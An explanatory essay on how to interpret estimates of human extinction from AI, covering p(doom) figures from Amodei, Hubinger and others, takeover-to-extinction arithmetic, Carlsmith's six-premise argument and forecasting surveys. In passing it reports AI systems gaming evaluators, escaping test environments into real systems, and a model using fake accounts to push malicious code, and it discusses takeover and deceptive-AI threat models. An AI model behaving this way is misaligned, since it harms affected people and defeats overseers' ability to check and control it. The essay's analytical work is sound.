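# How likely is human extinction from AI, and does a 25 percent estimate justify public concern?

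## Where the 25 percent figure comes from and the terms it depends on

People who build or study artificial intelligence sometimes estimate the probability that it will lead to catastrophe. This estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but "doom" has no agreed definition. According to the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates range from effectively zero to 99.99 percent, and one of the best known is 25 percent.

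The 25 percent figure comes from Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news outlet Axios, asked Amodei for a p(doom) at an Axios summit in Washington on 17 September 2025. "I really hate that term," Amodei replied. He then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI*.

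Amodei did not mention extinction in that answer, nor did he say what "badly" covers or by when it would happen. The best guide is the surrounding conversation, which Windows Central described in *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*. Much of it was about jobs. Amodei thought white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years and push unemployment into double digits, and he suggested taxing AI companies to help people through the change. The conversation also covered the models themselves, the newer of which had learned to cheat on tests by writing programs that trick the evaluator into giving a higher mark. When VandeHei asked whether Anthropic feared creating a monster, its co-founder Jack Clark answered "We worry a lot about that" and described research that looks inside models to find out what motivates them. Windows Central lists national security among the dangers too. So "badly"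 seems to include models that act on their own, threats to national security and mass unemployment. Humanity would survive mass unemployment and most security crises, and Amodei did not say how much of the 25 percent he would assign to extinction.

The answer did not define the event, so reporters supplied one. Axios told its readers that p(doom) was "specifically" the probability that AI destroys humanity, but its post on X about the same answer worded the question as whether AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar, in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, wrote of a "society-ending disaster". The 25 and 75 percent figures also add up to 100, which leaves no room for a future that goes moderately well or merely disappoints. Someone who had worked out the probability of a defined event would be unlikely to split the possibilities this way. The answer sounds more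 like a rough division between hopes and fears, given in reply to a question the speaker disliked.

Amodei had offered rough numbers before. At a conference in July 2023, he guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). Axios later gave his range as 10 to 25 percent for a "catastrophic outcome". He reaffirmed that range in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and the published summary describes the event as civilisational collapse. People could also survive that. In the same interview, he complained that people clip three seconds of "doom is coming" out of longer answers, and said his forecast about jobs had only ever been "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". The interview also discussed an aircraft with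 a 25 percent chance of crashing, which nobody would board. As The AI Corner quotes the exchange in *Dario Amodei's full picture*, 25 percent "is too high" and the goal is to make it much lower. Over three years, the numbers changed only a little, but the description of the event changed from "go wrong" to "really, really badly" to collapse.

### How the numbers reached a mass audience

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities. In response to critics who suspected marketing, Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026)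 that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His post said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which gives a time frame for extinction but no probability.

The figure of more than 10 percent came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend). Hubinger backed Coxon, said that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His statement is far more definite than Amodei's because it gives an event, a deadline and a lower bound. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up post, reported by Fox Business in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance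 to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger said he considered the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Other researchers echoed the warning in looser terms. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in a post that Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Losing control is a form of disempowerment, which people may or may not survive. Neither Marks nor Christiano gave a percentage in those posts.

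Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Politicians responded to Coxon within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the independent senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Leike and Sharma had issued much the same warning, so the argument itself can hardly explain the difference. The audience had changed, because that summer, as PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed within about a week of each other that models under test had escaped and got into real computer systems without permission, and many Americans had already turned against data centres. Lichtenberg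 also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more believable just because people keep hearing it. This can happen with true and false claims alike, so the 100 million views are not evidence about the size of the risk in either direction.

Sceptics raised different objections. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow class of product, agents that run for days with hacking tools and little supervision, which companies could simply stop developing. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought complete extinction so unlikely that it "isn't worth discussing", but considered AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure well worth debating. He credited Hubinger with at least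 being clear about which event he meant, since people often mean very different things by "existential risk".

In a video released by a safety nonprofit in late September, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". The Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, gives no deadline for his estimate. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told a summit in October that there was a one in three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. EconoTimes noted in *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* that he had also written "roughly one in three" in a Guardian essay five weeks earlier, but that figure was for an AI takeover, with no date. A takeover means that AI systems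 gain control of society against human wishes, and it need not kill anyone. The two estimates are consistent if Turner expects a takeover to come soon and nearly always to be fatal. Otherwise, he changed his mind, or "one in three" is too rough to distinguish the two risks. The last explanation is the most likely, because he called the estimate an intuitive judgement based on experience.

Older figures resurfaced along with the new ones. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has said 10 to 20 percent. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, describes this as a chance of extinction, while Lichtenberg describes it as a chance of catastrophe. Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20 percent, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess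 and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

| Speaker | Number | Event, as stated or reported | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | 10% or 20% | AI "will go wrong" | Not stated |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Amodei, June 2026 | 10–25% | Civilisational collapse | Not reported |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
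| Nanda, September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not reported |
| Turner, September 2026 | About one in three | AI takeover | Not stated |
| Turner, October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Within ten years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction or catastrophe, depending on the report | Not reported |
| Musk | Up to 20% | p(doom), undefined | Not reported |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | p(doom), undefined | Not reported |

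Only Hubinger's figure and Turner's second one specify both extinction and a date. The 25 percent figure specifies neither. The median estimate in a February 2026 survey of people at an AI safety summit was also 25 percent, but for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

### What a probability of this kind means

Hinton has said that people giving these estimates, presumably including himself, are "just giving you their gut feeling". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability implies expertise, which nobody has here because no one has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. This is a serious objection to giving "10 percent" much weight. But an event that can happen only once can still have a probability, as an ordinary case shows.

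Philosophers use the term credence for a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It is not a measured frequency, so it can apply to an event that happens only once. Suppose a woman wonders whether she locked her front door this morning, and she may choose between two tickets for the same prize. One pays if the door is locked, and the other pays if she draws a white ball, blindfolded, from a bag of 100. If she prefers the door ticket when the bag holds 90 white balls and the bag ticket when it holds 96, her credence that the door is locked is between 90 and 96 percent. Nobody could collect a prize on human extinction, but the same comparison shows what Hubinger means. He thinks AI is more likely to kill everyone within a decade than a blind draw is to produce a black ball from a bag of 100 that contains ten black ones.

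Credences in a claim and its negation also have to add up to 100 percent. If the commuter were 60 percent sure that the door was locked and 60 percent sure that it was unlocked, she would think it fair to pay 60 pence for each of two tickets, one on each possibility, that pay £1. She would spend £1.20 and get back £1, whatever she found at home. The rules exclude contradictions like this, but a person can be consistent and still badly wrong, so the rules don't answer Gold's question of why anyone should trust the number.

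Many statements about AI have an "if" in them, and the "if" changes what the number means. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Take a traveller who is catching a train to the airport. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the train runs late. If it does, she has a 50 percent chance of missing her flight; if it doesn't, 2 percent. Her overall chance of missing the flight is

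0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.116,

or about 12 percent. "Fifty percent if the train is late" and "12 percent" are both correct, and a friend who repeats the 50 without the "if" will alarm people for no reason.

Christiano's best-known remark from that September is conditional in the same way. He wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment," he expects humanity to permanently lose control of it, and that if that happens "most people could die". He did not say in that passage how likely anyone is to build such a system. A reader could agree with him and put the chance of losing control under his condition at 80 percent, but think there is only a 10 percent chance that the condition is met. For that reader, the chance of losing control this way is 0.80 × 0.10, or 8 percent. The same arithmetic applies to Amodei's answer. If one in five of the futures that go "really,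 really badly" ends in extinction, his 25 percent includes a 5 percent chance of extinction; if four in five do, it includes a 20 percent chance. These shares are invented for illustration. Amodei has given none, and his 25 percent is compatible with either.

Even a settled probability is not enough to decide what to do. Decision theorists use expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a driver can pay £4 for parking or risk a £60 fine, and estimates a 10 percent chance of meeting an inspector. Not paying has an expected cost of 0.10 × £60, or £6, so paying is the better choice even though the driver would probably avoid the fine. People often take precautions against unlikely events on this basis, without believing that the events will happen. The calculation is harder for extinction because it is difficult to know what value to use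 in place of the £60 fine.

### From the number to a reason for concern

An argument from "25 percent" to public concern depends on several things. It must specify the event, since mass unemployment and the death of everyone call for different responses. It needs an estimate of how likely that event is, reached by a method others can inspect, and some reason to trust the result. "Intuitive judgement" is an honest description of a method, but it gives others little to inspect. The argument also depends on the stakes and on whether any action would change the odds, because people have little to decide about a danger nobody can reduce. Finally, the public has to understand the number as it was meant. Axios observed that inside an AI company a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm. A weakness at one of these points doesn't necessarily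 defeat the argument. If the 25 percent falls to 5 when the event is "extinction" rather than things going "badly", concern may still be justified, depending on how much is at stake and how far anyone should trust the 5.

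## Which futures are being compared, and plausible versus likely

A probability of doom means little until the alternatives are clear, because they make up the rest of the 100 percent. Considering more possible futures than Amodei's two makes it easier to see what a single figure covers.

### Six possible futures

AI progress could slow down or stall, leaving AI as one more useful technology. In a managed transition, AI would become far more capable while people stay in control and enjoy large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. A slowdown or stall would avoid some dangers, but if these forecasters are right, more people would die of these diseases.

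The bad futures differ mainly in whether humanity can recover. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a disaster catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, as the Black Death did. They call it existential when humanity can never regain its full potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but they include two others in which people survive. AI systems could permanently disempower humanity, or a totalitarian regime could become impossible to remove. The regime would not be an AI takeover, because a few people would still hold power and use AI as their tool.

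These six futures overlap unless there is a rule for sorting them. An AI-enabled war in 2040 could come before a prosperous 2090, and AI systems could take control long before the last person dies. In the table below, each possible course of events therefore belongs only in the lowest row it reaches by 2100. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Future | Invented probability | Total for this row and all rows below |
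|---|---|---|
| Managed transition with large benefits | 40% | 100% |
| Slow or stalled progress | 20% | 60% |
| Severe but recoverable harm | 15% | 40% |
| Lasting rule by a few people using AI | 8% | 25% |
| Disempowerment with survivors | 10% | 17% |
| Extinction | 7% | 7% |

Someone with these beliefs could honestly give a p(doom) of 7, 17, 25 or 40 percent, depending on what they count as "doom". The 25 percent figure is the probability of an existential catastrophe, and extinction accounts for less than a third of it. Another person who says "25 percent" but means only extinction would appear to agree, yet thinks extinction is more than three times as likely.

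Even a carefully worded question can leave unclear which futures count. The February 2026 summit survey counted "permanent human disempowerment" along with extinction. A respondent with the beliefs in the table would answer 17 percent if they counted only disempowerment by AI systems, and 25 percent if they also counted a permanent dictatorship. One respondent said they would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another put extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad.

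### From takeover to extinction

Some of these events are special cases of others. For example, if AI systems take over and everyone then dies, that is both a takeover and an extinction. The probability of extinction by this route is the probability of a takeover multiplied by the probability of extinction given a takeover, so it can't be higher than the probability of a takeover.

Two people at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have published suitable numbers. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, wrote in 2026 that he puts AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction. Multiplying the two gives

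0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875,

or about 9 percent. The other 26 percentage points are takeovers that leave survivors.

The 9 percent figure combines Shlegeris's estimate of the chance that AI takes over within ten years with Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that a takeover causes human extinction within the following 300 years. Neither of them stated the combined figure, but Shlegeris did say that he mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what follows a takeover, which makes the combination less arbitrary. The figure leaves out takeovers after the ten years and extinctions that involve no takeover, such as one that people cause with an AI-designed weapon.

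The same arithmetic can check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent. If he expected nearly all of that risk to come through takeover and accepted Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction given takeover, he would have to put the chance of takeover above 40 percent. If he still attributes nearly all the risk to takeover but puts its chance lower, he must think takeovers are more likely to cause extinction than Greenblatt does, especially since his ten-year deadline is much shorter than Greenblatt's.

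Greenblatt's 25 percent comes mostly from the possibility that AI systems with total power would build industry on such a scale that it boils the oceans or strips the planet for materials. Humans would die as a side effect unless the AI had some reason to spare them. Greenblatt estimates that sparing them would delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even an AI that cared about people only very slightly might do it. He thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least this much motivation, either because it cares about people itself or because others, such as aliens it meets later, would reward it for keeping humans alive. It might still fail to act on such a weak motive, for instance if rival AIs were racing each other.

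After allowing for such failures, he puts extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent. He adds about 5 percent for killing during the takeover itself, as a way to win or keep power, and 4 percent for AI systems that actively want people dead. These add up to roughly 25 percent. In the takeovers that humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed, given a takeover, is therefore

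0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

which he rounds to 50. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* reached a similar view, putting the chance of billions of deaths nearer to 50 than to 99 percent.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and the result depends heavily on the 85 percent. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of the AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader argued that getting an AI to value actual humans, rather than some imitation of them, would take so much success in alignment that there would probably be no takeover. On that view, the chance of extinction given takeover would be around 85 or 90 percent, and the 9 percent would become about 30 percent. Nobody has observed an AI with this kind of power, so there is little evidence to settle the disagreement.

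Greenblatt doesn't think the chance of extinction should change much about what people do. Humanity would still lose control over the future in a takeover with survivors, so he would want to prevent a takeover whether the chance of extinction were 10 percent or 90. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on AI safety, but less helpful to a person who has heard that AI may kill their children and wants to know how likely that is.

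### Plausible and likely

An event is plausible, whatever its probability, if there is a coherent way for it to happen and nothing known rules that out. An event is likely if it is more probable than not, except where an official scale gives the word another threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, experts and superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions) thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. At a probability of 9 percent, or even 25 percent, extinction would be plausible but unlikely.

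The academic review *Extinction of the human species* covers the causes that researchers consider plausible and separately gives expert judgements of their likelihood, where they exist. For AI, a plausible cause has to involve future systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down.

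Whether an AI could then kill everyone is partly a physical question. For *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the sceptical hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. They looked at whether an AI could succeed through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change, but not at whether it would try.

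Nuclear weapons probably would not be enough to cause human extinction. If an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, it could not target everyone directly or irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Extinction by disease would also be difficult, because a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To bring a population of 8.2 billion below 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent.

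Vermeer's team still judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 percent lethality, though it would be hard to infect communities that isolated themselves. The AI would also need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help without realising the purpose, and keep itself running after humans were gone. Vermeer concluded that killing everyone would be very hard but not completely impossible. So even his sceptical analysis makes extinction plausible by the definition above.

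The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI much smarter than the RAND team would not have to choose from the team's list of methods. Its better argument was that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control by killing similarly few people could take as long as it liked to kill the rest, and could make people do much of the work.

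A commenter on the reply partly defended RAND, arguing that even a superhuman AI has to use some physical means, so a critic should be able to describe one that RAND missed. The Rotterdam example supports the claim that taking control requires few deaths, but most of the Dutch survived the occupation, which ended after five years. Whether extinction would follow an AI takeover depends on the AI's goals and whether anyone could remove it, which is close to the question Greenblatt tried to answer. Vermeer's obstacles therefore matter most for a sudden attack by an AI not yet in charge. They count more heavily against an estimate like Hubinger's than against one that allows 300 years after a takeover.

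### Why detailed stories seem likely

A plausible event can come to seem likely when someone tells a good story about it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied a version of this mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In an experiment published in 1983, they asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average was more than three times as high. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving it a cause, but the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations could also be suspended for other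 reasons.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, supplies causes of this kind at every step. In the story, systems called Agent-2 and Agent-3 greatly accelerate AI research by the middle of 2027, governments compete over them, and a misaligned superintelligence exists by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity. Each development follows naturally from the one before, so the story becomes easier to believe as it gets longer, even though each added step can only lower its probability. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A reader who found every step convincing would probably not guess that the whole story was more likely wrong than right.

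*AI 2027* describes one path through a very wide range of possibilities. In January 2026, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, put the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2027 at 10 percent and by 2195 at 90 percent. His colleague Eli Lifland's corresponding dates were 2028 and 2165. Quoting the story as a prediction for 2027 greatly overstates their confidence.

It is just as much of a mistake to dismiss an outcome because one story about it is improbable. Suppose there were 50 mutually exclusive ways for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, each with a probability of half a percent. Each would be very unlikely, but the probability that one of them would happen would be 25 percent. So criticizing the details of *AI 2027* lowers the probability of that sequence of events but has little effect on the probability of takeover in general. To lower that, a critic has to challenge an assumption that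 most of the stories share, such as that AI can automate AI research.

On that assumption, recent evidence has favoured the scenario. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, wrote in 2026 that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than it had expected. Kokotajlo had thought AI would need to manage tasks that take a person three years before it could fully automate coding, and he cut that requirement to one year. Faster progress makes the early part of the scenario more credible, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on people.

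A scenario can be worth preparing for without being likely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defence planners don't wait for agreement on the probability of a war over Taiwan before working out how to respond. Their RAND report, which language models mostly drafted under the direction of human researchers, recommends treating forecasts of advanced AI the same way. They also note that an official can learn little from a 20 percent forecast about whether a particular policy would change that probability.

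### What a large panel of forecasters expects

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts which futures they expect. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

In the first round, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from human-run laboratories. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days and develops new cancer cures on its own. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance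 and slow progress a 28 percent chance, leaving about half for the moderate scenario.

Those figures were forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities. As Bouchard (2025) noted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win the election, so we can't infer the probability of a win from the expected vote share.

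The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the answers could be. To adapt one of the examples, suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20 percent to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best forecast of the vote is

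0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361,

or 36 percent. Under the same assumptions, an expert who forecast a vote of 23 percent would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4 percent chance. It isn't possible to correct the published figures this way, because nobody knows how many people answered the question as written. One superforecaster admitted having misread it.

In response, the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking about the vote, since people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress has been, and a vote gives the institute a result to score forecasts against. But titotal would have asked for the experts' own probabilities as well, which seems better. The fault affects one of 18 questions, and the institute is right that its main findings don't depend on it.

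Bouchard originally complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a great deal of progress and that respondents could not choose a stall. One of the survey's authors replied that "best match" covers anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Software progress since then gives those panellists' view more support. In April 2026, on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success were ones that take people about an hour and a half. That rose to just over three hours by 8 May, when METR added Anthropic's Mythos model. But the complaint about the missing option still stands, because the answers do not distinguish people who expect steady, modest improvement from those who expect AI to stop improving.

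LEAP's question about 2040 avoids the problem with votes. It uses a ten-level scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. In 2025, experts on average gave a 63 percent chance that AI would reach at least Level 8 by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated the question in April and May 2026. Experts gave 35 percent to Level 8, 24 percent to Level 9 and 11 percent to Level 10, for a 70 percent chance of at least Level 8. Superforecasters put that chance at about 66 percent.

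Most panellists who answered both times changed their minds only a little. Their average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

The scale measures the size of a change, not whether it is good. An AI that cured most diseases and an AI that killed everyone could both reach Level 10, so the experts' 11 percent is not a p(doom). When the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public. A forecaster could expect a positive effect and still put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, since a good outcome would remain the most likely.

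## Building an estimate from a chain of argument and revising it

Most of the figures so far came from overall impressions. The alternative is to break the route to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply them. Someone who disagrees with the result can then find the step they dispute.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then working on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He focused on what he called APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such systems could outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and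 understand how power over people could help those plans succeed.

His argument has six premises. The probability of each premise after the first is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
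| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

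The first premise is a forecast of technical progress. Carlsmith drew on Open Philanthropy's investigations and on expert opinion, and he invited readers to substitute their own figure.

The second premise can hold even if nobody wants an AI that understands power. Carlsmith compares the incentive to a market for tables. If people buy tables and manufacturers can only make flammable ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. Companies would likewise build APS systems if those were the best at useful work. He gave the premise a 20 percent chance of being false, mostly because collections of narrow, specialised programs might be able to do the same jobs.

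Carlsmith found the third premise much harder to judge. Developers select systems that perform well on measurable tasks, without directly controlling or understanding their goals, so he expected a fully trustworthy APS system to be very difficult to build. But a dangerous one would have to look good enough to use. It might pretend to be safer than it was, though he considered this a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be watching for. He also thought ordinary tests would expose many problems, and that companies would fear regulation, lawsuits and public anger.

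The trillion dollars in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, giving people a chance to prevent larger ones. But he also expected that many organisations would have the technology, that the less responsible ones would use it despite the risk, and that the rest would feel pressure to keep up.

Carlsmith thought humanity would probably keep or regain control even after AI caused a trillion dollars of damage. Governments could ban the systems responsible, much as nuclear accidents had led countries such as the United States to rely less on nuclear power. But governments might act too late if AI was speeding up its own development, or if dangerous systems behaved well until nobody could stop them. The sixth premise is a value judgement, and Carlsmith admitted he hadn't thought about it very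 much. A person who expected AI systems to create a good future on their own would give it far less than 95 percent.

Carlsmith's 5.4 percent is an estimate of the chance of disempowerment, not extinction. Multiplying it by Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction given a takeover gives an extinction risk of about 1.4 percent.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without new figures for the separate premises.

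### What has changed since 2021

Carlsmith made his original estimates before ChatGPT existed, and later events have affected some premises much more than others. The first premise looks stronger because the experts on the LEAP panel gave a 70 percent chance that AI would change society at least as much as electricity did by 2040, while Carlsmith's estimate was for 2070. The second looks stronger too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers increasingly use AI systems as agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy, which requires planning.

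Suppose that both premises were now certain. The other four would give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099,

or about 10 percent. The estimate nearly doubles, although nobody has become more pessimistic about how the systems would behave.

The third and fourth premises are harder to update. In the summer of 2026, AISI reported on a hacking exercise in which it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without its usual hacking safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve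 malicious code. Carlsmith expected warnings of this sort, and they make it easier to believe that a commercially attractive model could get out of control. But the damage was far below a trillion dollars, and the model was apparently trying to finish its task, not to gain lasting power.

Nothing has tested the fifth premise directly, but there is some evidence about Carlsmith's main worry there, which was that automated AI research would leave too little time to respond. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. No event could settle the sixth premise, since people can agree about who holds power and still disagree about how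 bad that is.

The third and fifth premises also show how much the answer depends on the inputs. Carlsmith gave both 40 percent. Halving both to 20 percent, with the other four unchanged, reduces the product to 1.3 percent, and doubling both to 80 percent raises it to 21 percent. The second result is 16 times the first, yet neither 20 nor 80 percent would be a strange answer to such difficult questions. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1 to 40 percent. He also said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

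### Four ways to survive

One can also build an estimate by listing the ways humanity might survive, rather than what must happen for it to lose. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with an argument that makes two claims: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either claim is false, and they describe two ways each could be false.

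AI might never become powerful enough to cause human extinction. In a "technical plateau", the science turns out to be too difficult. The authors doubt that such a plateau would last, given the money and talent going into AI, and they point out that millions of systems with only human-level intelligence could be dangerous. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. Companies and countries would find a ban hard to agree on, because each gains from continuing while the whole world shares the risk. The authors think an accident could lead to a ban, but only if an AI system was clearly at fault and a small adjustment couldn't fix the problem.

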